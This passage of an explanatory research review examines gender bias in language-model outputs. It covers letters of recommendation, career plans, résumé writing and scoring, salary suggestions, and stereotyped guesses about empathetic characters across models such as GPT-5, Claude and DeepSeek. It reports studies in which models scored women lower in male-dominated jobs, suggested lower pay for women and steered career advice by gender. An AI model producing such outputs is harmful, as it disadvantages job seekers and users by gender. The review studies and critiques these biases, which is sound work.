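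The difference between the models' answers for women and men also depended on the job, and was largest in male-dominated jobs such as carpenter and painter. In law and public safety, the answers for men contained more language about risk, and in administrative jobs, the answers for women contained more about emotion and belonging. The jobs themselves also affected the answers, which had more social language in healthcare and more language about power in business.

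#### A replication in English and Italian

Memon (2026) repeated the experiment in a master's thesis at the University of Padua, *Comparative analysis of gender bias in interview responses*. Memon used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 50 names for each gender, and the same 60 jobs and five questions. This produced 29,411 usable answers in English and the same number in Italian. Empath, an open-source program, counted words in 20 categories, 12 of which Memon classed as agentic and eight as communal.

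In English, only five categories differed significantly. Answers for women had more words about affection, friends, parties and sympathy, and answers for men had more about aggression. Achievement and power, two categories that Kong and colleagues had associated with men, showed no clear difference.

Even the statistically significant differences were tiny. Women's answers had about 10% more words about friends than men's, a difference of less than one-twentieth of a standard deviation. The p-values are also probably too low, because Memon treated all the answers as independent although nearly 300 came from each name.

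Men's and women's answers in Italian differed in 13 categories, always in the stereotyped direction. Men's answers now contained more words about achievement, power and pride. Women's answers contained 45% more words about affection. This was the largest difference in the experiment, but it was only 0.17 standard deviations.

Memon attributes the larger gap in Italian to grammatical gender. Many Italian job titles have separate forms for men and women, such as *infermiere* and *infermiera* for a nurse, so the Italian prompts signalled gender twice, in the name and in the job title. This is a reasonable explanation, but DeepSeek also translated every Italian answer into English before the words were counted, which could have added or removed gendered wording. The thesis also reports conflicting results for four agentic categories in Italian, including strength and independence. Men score higher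 in its table of averages, but women score higher in its table of test results. None of the four differences was significant, but the conflict is a reason to check the underlying data before relying on the Italian results.

Empath's 20 categories did not include one for analytical words, so the thesis has no result for that half of the stereotype.

### What newer models write

The most direct test of a newer model's letters involved recommendations for hospital residencies in the United States, where women make up only about 20% of orthopaedic surgery residents. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 prompts describing different relationships between a doctor and an applicant. They submitted each prompt twice to GPT-5 through ChatGPT in October 2025, once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric". They turned off memory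 and deleted each conversation before starting the next.

The main stereotyped measures showed no clear difference:

| LIWC measure | Men | Women | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal words | 0.88% | 0.86% | 0.86 |
| Agentic words | 2.15% | 2.11% | 0.76 |
| Insight words | 3.75% | 3.80% | 0.77 |
| Analytical style (score from 1 to 99) | 78.2 | 75.5 | 0.11 |

Each letter had about 300 words, so Hannah and Eric each received fewer than three communal words per letter on average. Of these measures, the insight category is the closest to a count of reasoning words, since it includes "knowledgeable" and "complexity". The match is not very close, though, because the category also includes "determined" and "organized".

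Three other measures did differ. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns (p = 0.005), more auxiliary verbs such as "can" (p = 0.045) and more words about communication (p = 0.047). The researchers then repeated the experiment with the name "Alex", changing only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable" (p = 0.003).

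The differences that Mao and colleagues call "systematic" look more like chance. They ran 30 tests for each of the two versions of the experiment, excluding two categories that only count gendered words such as "her". If there were no real differences, about three of the 60 tests would be significant at the 5% level, and they found four. None of the four would remain significant under Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of 30 p-values to be below 0.0017.

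GPT-5's letters may still differ by gender. The researchers calculated that 30 pairs were enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed one half that size, like the difference in agency that Wan and colleagues found in 2023.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that GPT-5 describes women as warmer. The communal word list for these letters includes "empathetic", which GPT-5 had used mostly for women in Ullasci's experiment a few weeks earlier. The prompts may explain the contrast. Ullasci's profiles had an explicit gender label and little else to describe, while the letters had names, pronouns and an account of how the doctor knew the applicant. The letters were also all for surgeons, whereas many of Ullasci's women got suggestions for jobs where empathy is clearly useful.

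#### Career plans

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of text, career plans for students. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger and newer model than Llama 3 8B, wrote the plans from four short biographies that were identical for women and men except for names and pronouns. The researchers used 100 names for each gender and scored the plans with the classifier from Wan and Chang.

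On average, 61.0% of sentences in plans for men were agentic, compared with 59.1% in plans for women (p = 0.105). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points in favour of women to 4.2 in favour of men. The result is therefore compatible with a small gap like the one in the 2023 letters, but not with a large one.

The classifier could detect a difference when there was one. The researchers tested this by instructing the same model to suggest stereotyped careers, and the share of agentic sentences fell to 28.8% for women and stayed about the same for men.

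But even the neutral prompt told the model to avoid gender stereotypes, so the result shows that Llama 3.3 can write nearly balanced career plans when asked, not what it writes by default.

Hossain and colleagues also asked 40 university students to write plans from the same biographies without AI. The students' plans for men were 11.7 points more agentic than those for women, a much larger gap than the model's. With only 20 plans for each gender, the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.045). Still, this compares people and models more fairly than the professor reviews do, because the students and the model wrote about the same invented candidates.

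### Warm women or analytical men?

Most of these experiments tested whether models describe women as warmer, but none counted how often a model called a candidate "analytical" or "strategic".

| Study | Models | Warm women | Analytical men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Alpaca | Tested as communal against agentic sentences: supported | Not tested separately |
| Wan and Chang | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Tested in the same way: supported | Not tested separately |
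| Kaplan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Tested: supported on most prompts | Writing style only: direction varied |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude | Tested: supported | Writing style only: higher for men |
| Memon | DeepSeek | Tested: small differences, larger in Italian | Not tested |
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-5 | Tested: no clear difference | Writing style and insight words: no clear difference |
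| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Tested as communal against agentic sentences: no clear difference | Not tested separately |

Kaplan and colleagues published all 1,400 of their letters, so anyone could fill the gap for GPT-3.5 without a new experiment by counting how often "analytical" and "strategic" describe the women and the men.

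## Do AI-written résumés differ by gender, and are they scored differently?

A recommendation letter is mostly praise, so the model writing it has plenty of room to choose warm or forceful words. A résumé is supposed to list facts, but a model given little more than a candidate's occupation and gender has to make up most of them. An employer may then use a model to score the résumé. A gender difference could arise in the writing, the scoring, or both.

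*Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, 16 November 2026), from a project at Bocconi University, tested both whether AI-written résumés differ by gender and whether they are scored differently. A smaller German study looked only at the writing. It found no general gender difference in agentic or communal words, although a simple program could usually tell the men's résumés from the women's.

### The Bocconi experiment

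*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers varied only the candidate's gender in the prompt, then asked the models to rate how suitable each candidate was and suggest a salary.

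The researchers assigned gender at random, so an electrician's résumé was as likely to be a woman's as a man's. This avoids the problem in Ullasci's second experiment, where GPT-5 chose the gender, which made the effects of gender and job hard to separate.

The study in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) was registered in May 2024, long before these models existed. It has three conditions: the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that he is a man, or told nothing about gender. If women's and men's résumés differ, the third condition can show which are closer to what the model writes by default.

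### What the women's résumés emphasised

According to Antipov, the women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, willingness to help colleagues and readiness to take on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. Friendliness and helpfulness are communal traits, so this supports the common claim that models describe women as warm and empathetic. Antipov mentions no difference in how often the models called candidates analytical or strategic.

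The extra duties are a different kind of evidence from the adjectives in the GPT-5 experiment. Suppose two invented résumés both describe an engineer as "reliable", but one adds "trains new colleagues and organises team events" and the other adds "redesigned the testing process". Few word lists would capture the difference, but a manager looking for someone to promote might well prefer the second engineer.

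Models can also invent different careers for men and women. Stanford University (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male or female names. It made the women younger and less experienced. When the researchers asked it to evaluate the résumés, it gave the highest ratings to older men, even when their résumés were based on the same initial information as the women's. Removing the warm adjectives from those résumés would not have helped the women much, because their work histories would still have been shorter.

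### Guessing the gender from the text

The Bocconi researchers also removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the résumés, then trained a classifier to predict the gender given in the prompt. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if half the résumés were women's. The classifier couldn't infer gender from occupation, because gender was random within each occupation.

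An accuracy of 81% sounds like evidence of a large difference, and in one sense it is. Suppose that the classifier gives every résumé a score for how male it looks, and that the scores for men and women follow two bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 81% then requires a d of about 1.76. The letters that ChatGPT wrote for Wan and colleagues in 2023 differed in agency by a d of only about 0.27. Someone who knew nothing about a letter except its agency score would guess the gender correctly about 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

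But a classifier isn't limited to one clue. If the clues are independent, their differences combine like this:

combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

About 42 independent clues, each with a d of 0.27, would be enough to reach 81% accuracy, though real clues overlap, so it would take more of them. A single clue with a d of 1.76 would also be enough. The accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the women's résumés differed from the men's slightly in many ways or greatly in one, or whether the differences had anything to do with stereotypes.

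Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't apply to real applicants either. Models wrote the texts about invented people, while a real applicant has a work history and can rewrite whatever the model produces.

### The German résumés

Leininger and colleagues used a classifier that shows which words it relies on. They started with 30 real profiles from Chemistree, a German job-matching company. The profiles were questionnaire answers about experience, skills and preferences, with no names, ages or genders. They combined each profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. They set every candidate's age to 40, and each man shared a surname with a woman.

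For each of the resulting 1,200 combinations, the researchers asked a model to act as a career coach, write a résumé in German and fill in any missing details realistically. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

They then deleted the personal details and merged the male and female forms of job titles. After also removing very common words and reducing the rest to their basic forms, they gave every word in every résumé a weight:

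weight = (times the word occurs in the résumé) × (log(number of résumés / number containing the word) + 1)

The weight is larger for words that few résumés contain. With 1,200 résumés, a word that occurs once in a résumé gets a weight of about 1.7 if half the résumés contain it, and about 5.6 if only 12 do.

The classifier multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the candidate has a male name. Training penalises large coefficients, so most of them shrink to exactly zero and only a short list of useful words remains. The researchers trained the classifier on about four-fifths of the profiles and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different splits. They kept all 40 résumés from each profile on the same side of the split so that the classifier could not benefit from memorising a profile.

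| Model | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly | Words used to guess gender, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 11.0 |

Chance is 50% for both gender and ethnicity. The other two sizes of Qwen gave similar results for gender, 63.6% for the smallest and 68.7% for the largest. The classifier could hardly tell Turkish names from German ones in any of the models. It sometimes treated *Muttersprache* (mother tongue) and *Austausch* (exchange, as in "intercultural exchange") as signs of a Turkish name, but these words helped little.

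#### One word for "specialist"

The classifier needed so few words because one of them, *Fachkraft*, was very informative. It is the gender-neutral German word for a specialist, alongside the male *Fachmann* and the female *Fachfrau*. For all three models in the table, *Fachkraft* indicated a woman's résumé, and the classifier selected it in all 30 repetitions.

For GPT-4o-mini, the other word it always selected was the merged form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, which was a sign of a man's résumé. For Gemini, the word was *Profi*, short for "professional".

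For GPT-4o-mini, a one-standard-deviation increase in a résumé's weight for *Fachkraft*, with all else equal, multiplied the odds that the résumé belonged to a man by e^(−0.991), or about 0.37. For Gemini, it multiplied them by about 0.21. *Profi* had a much smaller effect, raising the odds by about 14%.

Leininger and colleagues conclude that the clues come mainly from subtle choices between neutral words rather than openly gendered language. That is right for *Fachkraft* and *Profi*, but less convincing for *Fachmann*, which is an openly male word. Merging it with *Fachfrau* hides the ending, but the merged form still points to a man if the model usually calls women *Fachkraft*.

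Part of what the classifier found may therefore be left over from German grammar. The choice between *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* doesn't imply a difference in warmth or ability. Merging all three words and retraining the classifier would show how much information about gender remains. If the accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the problem would be incomplete anonymization, which would be quite easy to fix.

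Qwen 3 8B came closer to a familiar stereotype. The words that pointed to a man included *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented), which resembles the agentic traits in research on job advertisements. But both words had far less effect than *Fachkraft*.

### How can a classifier succeed when word counts don't differ?

Leininger and colleagues also counted agentic and communal words, using German word lists from the Technical University of Munich. They found no consistent gender difference across the models, but they compared the distributions in charts and reported no significance test. The result is therefore better evidence against a large gap than a small one. Two bell curves whose means differ by 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27) overlap by about 89%, and few people would notice that difference in a chart.

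Even if the word counts were exactly equal, the classifier could still succeed. Here is an invented example with 100 résumés for each gender:

| Word | Men's résumés containing it | Women's résumés containing it | Place on the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 30 | 10 | Agentic |
| Determined | 10 | 30 | Agentic |
| Supportive | 25 | 25 | Communal |
| Fachkraft | 15 | 85 | Not listed |

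If no word occurs more than once in a résumé, a researcher using the list would count 40 agentic words and 25 communal ones for each gender and report no difference. But someone who guesses "woman" whenever *Fachkraft* appears, and "man" otherwise, will be correct for 170 of the 200 résumés (85%).

The list misses the pattern because it has no entry for *Fachkraft* and because it adds "ambitious" and "determined" together, so their opposite differences cancel. A classifier has a separate coefficient for each word and can use any difference between the groups, meaningful or not.

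Conversely, if women's résumés contained slightly more communal words, a word count over thousands of résumés could detect it, while a classifier that relied on this difference alone would do little better than chance. A word list is better for finding out whether women come across as warmer, since *Fachkraft* has no bearing on warmth. A classifier is clearly better for checking whether an anonymized résumé still reveals someone's gender.

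This explains how a set of résumés can have balanced word counts and still reveal gender. It doesn't fully explain why the Bocconi researchers found more emphasis on friendliness and helping in women's résumés, while the German study found no consistent difference in communal words. The most plausible reason is the amount of detail in the prompt. The German profiles contained about 95 answers each, and the questionnaire let people choose strengths such as empathy and the ability to analyse. When the prompt already lists someone's strengths, the model doesn't have to rely as much on the name to infer them. The Bocconi results support this explanation, because the gender differences in the content of the résumés shrank when the researchers gave the models detailed information about education and experience.

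Other explanations are possible. The studies used different languages and mostly different models, and the German prompts indicated gender only through names. The Bocconi result also covers extra duties, which a list of communal words would mostly miss. Running a communal word list on the Bocconi résumés would show whether the difference comes from the texts or from how the researchers measured them.

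### An average gap of almost zero

The six models gave women and men almost the same scores on average. But Antipov reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, women scored higher than men by about the same margin.

An invented example with three equally common kinds of job shows how the gaps cancel:

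| Jobs | Men's average score | Women's average score | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Mixed | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Female-dominated | 78 | 80 | +2 |
| All jobs | 79.3 | 79.3 | 0 |

This model treats women and men differently in two of the three kinds of job, but an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would call it fair. The bonus for women who apply to be nurses does not help a woman who applies to be an electrician.

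The average also depends on which jobs the researcher includes:

average gap = sum over kinds of job of (share of the sample × gap)

If 60% of the jobs in the example were male-dominated and 20% female-dominated, the average gap would be 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.8, and the auditor would report a bias against women. If the shares were reversed, the same model would seem biased against men.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the paper, he says the models mirror the labour market, penalising whichever gender is in the minority. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) had already found a similar pattern in open models.

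A good way to avoid the cancellation is to plot each occupation's gap against the share of women who work in it and look for a slope, because random noise is as likely to tilt the line up as down. Averaging the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their direction, which gives 1.3 points in the example, is worse because noise would make the average positive even for a perfectly fair model.

#### Did the researchers choose the split afterwards?

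With 98 occupations, a researcher can nearly always find a group in which women do worse. The public part of Elass's registration lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It doesn't mention splitting the occupations by their share of women.

This is not much of a worry, because Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had already reported that the effects were strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. They did so in the abstract of a December 2024 seminar with the same title as the registration, so they can't have got the idea from the scores of models that came out later.

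The abstract also differs from the 2026 paper in that it reports discrimination against women and mentions no advantage for them in any occupation. Newer models may have less overall bias, or the mix of occupations may have changed, but the abstract is too short to tell.

### Is it the wording or the label?

A woman's résumé could get a lower score because of what it contains or because the model knows that she is a woman. To separate the two, researchers can take the text that a model wrote for a woman and score it twice, once with each label. Suppose that the scores in a male-dominated job are:

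- 80 for the man's text with the label "male"
- 79 for the woman's text with the label "male"
- 78 for the woman's text with the label "female"

The total gap is 2 points (80 − 78), with one point from the wording (80 − 79) and one from the gender label (79 − 78). These numbers are invented, but Antipov reports that the wording of the résumés did affect scores in the experiment, and that the models sometimes scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender.

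Adding detail to the prompts provides further evidence that these are separate effects. It made the women's and men's résumés more alike, but the bias in scoring persisted. A company that gets its résumé-writing tool to treat everyone alike therefore can't assume that its screening tool will do the same. (Telling the models to be neutral also made little difference.)

The effect of the wording is harder to interpret than the effect of the label. A model may give a candidate a lower score because the wording suggests she is probably a woman. Or it may give helping colleagues less weight than technical work when scoring applicants for an electrician's job, in which case a man with the same résumé would get the same low score. The German results can't show which explanation is right. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to infer someone's gender from a text is a precondition for discrimination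 based on that inference, but doesn't prove that it happens.

### From a lower score to a missed interview

A gap of 2.7% can matter because employers who screen automatically usually set a cutoff, and a small difference in scores can move many people across it. In the Bocconi simulation of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first filter in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs.

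A small bias, such as a 2.7% gap in average scores, affects more candidates when a model gives nearly everyone a similar score. Suppose that men average 80 points, women average 2.7% less (77.8), and the cutoff is 80, so half the men pass. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 41% of the women pass, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 20, about 46% pass, and the gap is only 4 points.

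A 4.8-point gap also matters more when fewer people pass. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, women's chances are about a tenth lower than men's. If only 10% of men pass, the same gap means that 5.2% of women do, roughly half the men's rate.

These results come from a controlled experiment in English that used the American labour market as its reference, and no real employer rejected anyone. Carrasco Farré calls the differences small but points out that one model can apply them to thousands or even millions of applications.

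### Suggested pay

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested salaries about 1.6% lower for women than for men with comparable details. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79, or nearly $950 a year. In occupations where the real gender pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186 a month, or 3.7%. Even this is small compared with the real pay gap, and Carrasco Farré notes in SMC España's collection that the average gap the models suggested is far below it.

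Unlike the gap in scores, the gap in pay didn't cancel out across occupations. Women and men had almost equal average scores, so if the models had only suggested more money for candidates they rated higher, average pay should have been about equal too. Women's lower pay therefore probably isn't just a result of their lower ratings in some jobs. It could come from text about salaries, in which women tend to earn less, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found an even sharper contrast, with models more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommending lower pay for her.

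A chatbot's salary suggestion can also do harm even if no employer uses a model. A woman who asks what salary to request in an interview may take the answer as an objective estimate, and she has no way of knowing that the chatbot would have suggested a higher one to a man.

The result for pay depended partly on how the prompt indicated gender. The Bocconi researchers repeated the test with male and female first names instead of gender labels. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for them.

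## Do models hold the belief that women are more empathetic, and where does it come from?

Calling a particular woman empathetic is different from asserting that women are more empathetic than men. The experiments on adjectives, letters and résumés tested the first. To test the second, researchers either ask a model outright whether it agrees with a stereotype, or describe an empathetic person and ask the model to guess the person's gender. ("Belief" is only shorthand here for a consistent pattern of answers.)

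Guessing goes from trait to gender, the reverse of describing, and the guesses can be much more lopsided than the descriptions. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(woman | empathetic) = P(empathetic | woman) × P(woman) / P(empathetic)

In Ullasci's first experiment, 16 answers about women and 3 about men contained "empathetic". Guessing that the candidate is a woman would be right for 84% of these answers (16 / 19), so a model that always gives the likelier answer would say "woman" every time. A model can therefore guess "woman" almost every time even though more than half of the answers about women didn't contain "empathetic".

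The formula also contains P(woman), the probability the model assigns to "woman" before taking the trait into account. If that probability is high, the model will answer "woman" for almost any trait.

### Guessing the gender of an empathetic character

*Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (Dai, Ma and Wu, 2025) compared six models with 626 adults, about half Chinese and half Western. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, all older than GPT-5. People and models read 12 one-sentence stories and said whether the main character was more likely a man or a woman. Each model did this 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English.

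The models chose "woman" 91% of the time and the people 55%. The table shows the gap between them in standard deviations (Cohen's d) for three facets of empathy:

| Facet | Example of a story | Gap in Chinese | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | Gets upset when someone else cries | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| Attention to feelings | Wants to know what happened when someone cries | 1.85 | 2.64 |
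| Behavioural empathy | Tries to comfort someone who is crying | 1.45 | 2.27 |

The gaps between models and people are very large. The smallest is for emotional empathy in English, because Western adults shared that stereotype and chose "woman" 76% of the time, compared with 58% for Chinese adults. For the other two facets of empathy, people were split almost evenly.

The result shows that the models associated empathy with women very consistently. It is weaker evidence of how strong the association is, because the prompt allowed only two answers. There were also no control stories, such as one about a character who opens a window, so nobody can tell how many of the "woman" answers were prompted by empathy and how many came from a general tendency to assume a woman.

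#### Language and a stated identity

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues told the same models to act as a man or a woman before reading the stories, and added "don't know" as an answer option. The models chose "woman" 91% of the time when playing a woman and 67% when playing a man. The gap ranged from 0.28 to 2.58 standard deviations, depending on the facet and the language.

Dai and colleagues conclude that a female identity strengthens the stereotype, but a model told to act as a woman may just give the character its own assigned gender. The people in the first experiment showed signs of this, leaning slightly towards their own gender. For attention to feelings, women chose "woman" 54% of the time and men did so 43% of the time. Control stories would help distinguish these two explanations too.

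Models answered "woman" 87% of the time in English and 71% of the time in Chinese. Most of this difference came from models playing a man. For attention to feelings, the share of "woman" answers was about 40 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English when the model played a man, and about 11 points lower when it played a woman.

Experiments showed the language effect but did not establish its cause. Dai and colleagues suggest that English activates the stereotype because it marks gender more than Chinese does, in pronouns such as "he" and "she". They argue that culture can't be the whole explanation, since the Western adults held a stronger stereotype than the Chinese adults only for emotional empathy. That is reasonable, but English and Chinese training texts also differ in many ways besides grammar.

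#### University subjects and careers

The third experiment tested whether the association affects advice. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model ranked 16 university subjects, and separately 16 careers, for a user who was female, male or of unstated gender. The models rated half of the options, such as psychology and nursing, as requiring a lot of empathy, and the other half, such as mathematics and mechanical engineering, as requiring little. Dai and colleagues chose the two halves to be about equally attractive overall.

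The table gives odds ratios for a higher ranking, compared with a user of unstated gender. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Task and language | High empathy, women | High empathy, men | Low empathy, women | Low empathy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, English | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Subjects, Chinese | 2.70 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| Careers, English | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
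| Careers, Chinese | 2.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.17 |

The low-empathy columns add little independent evidence. In a ranking, moving nursing up has to move something else down.

In English, stating that the user was a man changed the rankings much more than stating that the user was a woman. For high-empathy subjects, the odds of a higher ranking fell by a factor of about 3.4 for men and rose by a factor of 1.2 for women. A man who asks about becoming a nursery teacher may therefore lose more from this stereotype than a woman.

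The weaker stereotype in Chinese didn't reliably lead to more equal advice. For high-empathy subjects, the women's odds ratio was 4.1 times the men's in English and 5.2 times in Chinese. For careers, it was 7.0 times the men's in English and 5.7 times in Chinese.

It is also unclear whether empathy caused the difference. Nursing and primary teaching require empathy, but mostly women do these jobs, and a model could recommend them to women for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent careers and vary only how much empathy they require.

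The careers also give some indirect evidence about analytical traits. The four that leaned most towards men were accountant, blockchain developer, astronomer and mathematician. Construction worker, mechanical engineer and electrician leaned less towards men, although their reputation is about as masculine. That pattern fits an association between men and analysis, but the models may have ranked manual jobs low for everyone, which would leave less room for a difference.

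Dai and colleagues also analysed the reasons the models gave. In the reasons for recommended careers, words about helping and caring made up 2.72% of the text for women and 1.08% for men, while the text for men scored slightly higher on LIWC's measure of analytical style (74.0 to 69.9). As with GPT-5's adjectives, the suggested jobs could explain this, since a reason for becoming a counsellor will mention helping people.

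### Twelve models on the same stereotypes

Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, tested 12 models with a set of 14 experiments, called probes, which include several ways of asking about the same stereotypes. Three of them go from trait to gender:

- **A guess.** The model reads a sentence such as "I am emotional" and says whether men, women or neither are more likely to say it.
- **A character with a motto.** The model writes a character profile for a novel, based on the same kind of sentence, and the software counts the pronouns.
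- **A character with a trait.** The model writes a profile of, say, a "nurturing" character.

A fourth probe simply asks the model whether it agrees with statements such as "Women are emotional".

According to GenderBench's documentation, the score on *Gest*, its guessing probe, is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that reverse the stereotype. A model that gives the stereotyped answer 70% of the time, the reverse 10% of the time and "neither" 20% of the time scores 0.6. *GestCreative*, its motto probe, compares how often the characters are men for stereotypically male mottoes and for stereotypically female ones.

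These are the scores that GenderBench (2025) published, where 0 is the least biased result possible and 1 the most:

| Model | Agrees with the stereotype | Guess | Character with a motto | Character with a trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
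| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Each of the 12 models rarely agreed with a stereotype when asked directly, but all of them gave stereotyped guesses and wrote stereotyped characters to some degree, except Gemini 2.0 Flash when it was given a trait.

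The guesses don't predict the characters well. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score for guessing and the lowest for mottoes, and the correlation between the two scores across the 12 models is about −0.64. One likely reason is that a model that has learned to choose the "neither" option will score near zero on the guess, but still has to pick a pronoun when it writes about a character.

Pikuliak also had the models write reference letters and other business documents for men and women, and counted stereotyped words. The scores were between 0 and 0.02. The probes don't share a scale, but this still suggests that a model can associate a trait with women and hardly show it when describing a particular woman at work.

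It's hard to say whether the guesses count as beliefs, because someone who thinks the sexes are equally emotional might still answer that women are more likely to *say* "I am emotional". GenderBench's documentation calls these "trick questions" and warns that they may be too artificial.

#### Emotional women and rational men

The guessing and motto probes cover 16 stereotypes, including that women are emotional and empathetic and that men are rational. The published scores combine all 16, so they can't show whether, for example, GPT-4o associates empathy with women more strongly than it associates reason with men. Rerunning the probes could show this, because the software calculates results for each stereotype.

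Even a separate score for "rational" would need careful interpretation. One of GenderBench's sample sentences, "I did not let my emotions take over", seems to belong to the rational stereotype, but it describes emotional control, and a person can be calm without being analytical. A model could link that sentence to men solely because it links emotion to women.

Research in other languages has the same gap. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models stereotypes in German and asked for a persona, and every model favoured the stereotyped gender. *Gender representation in large language models* tested 24 open models in six languages on traits including agency, communality and giftedness, and found that traditional stereotypes persisted with varying strength. Giftedness is closer to being analytical than agency is, but neither is the same trait.

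### Where could the association come from?

Researchers have tested how the prompt affects the empathy stereotype, but their experiments on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, have mostly covered occupations or race. The link between training text and the empathy stereotype is largely an inference.

#### Training text

Word embeddings show that ordinary text contains gender associations a model could learn. When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, they found that embeddings learned from web text placed female names closer to family words and male names closer to career words. Female terms were also closer to the arts, and male terms to mathematics and science. Neither comparison measures empathy or analytical ability, but the first is close to the common claim that models describe women as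 empathetic, and the second to the claim that they describe men as analytical.

Books associate men with reason more directly. Neuroscience News' *Women are beautiful, men rational* describes an analysis of 3.5 million books. Common descriptions of men included "righteous", "rational" and "brave", while "beautiful" and "sexy" were among the most frequent adjectives for women.

Word frequencies in books are a poor guide to what GPT-5 wrote. It called women empathetic and used "analytical" about equally for men and women. If it had copied the pattern in books, it would have called men analytical and commented on women's looks. But books are only part of a model's training data, and a request for career advice calls for different adjectives from a novel.

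A stronger test is to trace an association from a model's training data to its output. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes research that did this for OLMo, whose developer publishes its training data. Associations between gender and occupation were stronger in the model's output than in the data. To prove that the data caused the model's associations, researchers would have to train the same model on altered text. Dai and colleagues also attribute the empathy stereotype to training text, but they didn't examine any.

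#### Post-training

Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of training. The first, the base model, was trained only to predict text. The developer then trained it to imitate example answers, next to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally to solve tasks with checkable results. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender, and a second model identified each person's gender from the text.

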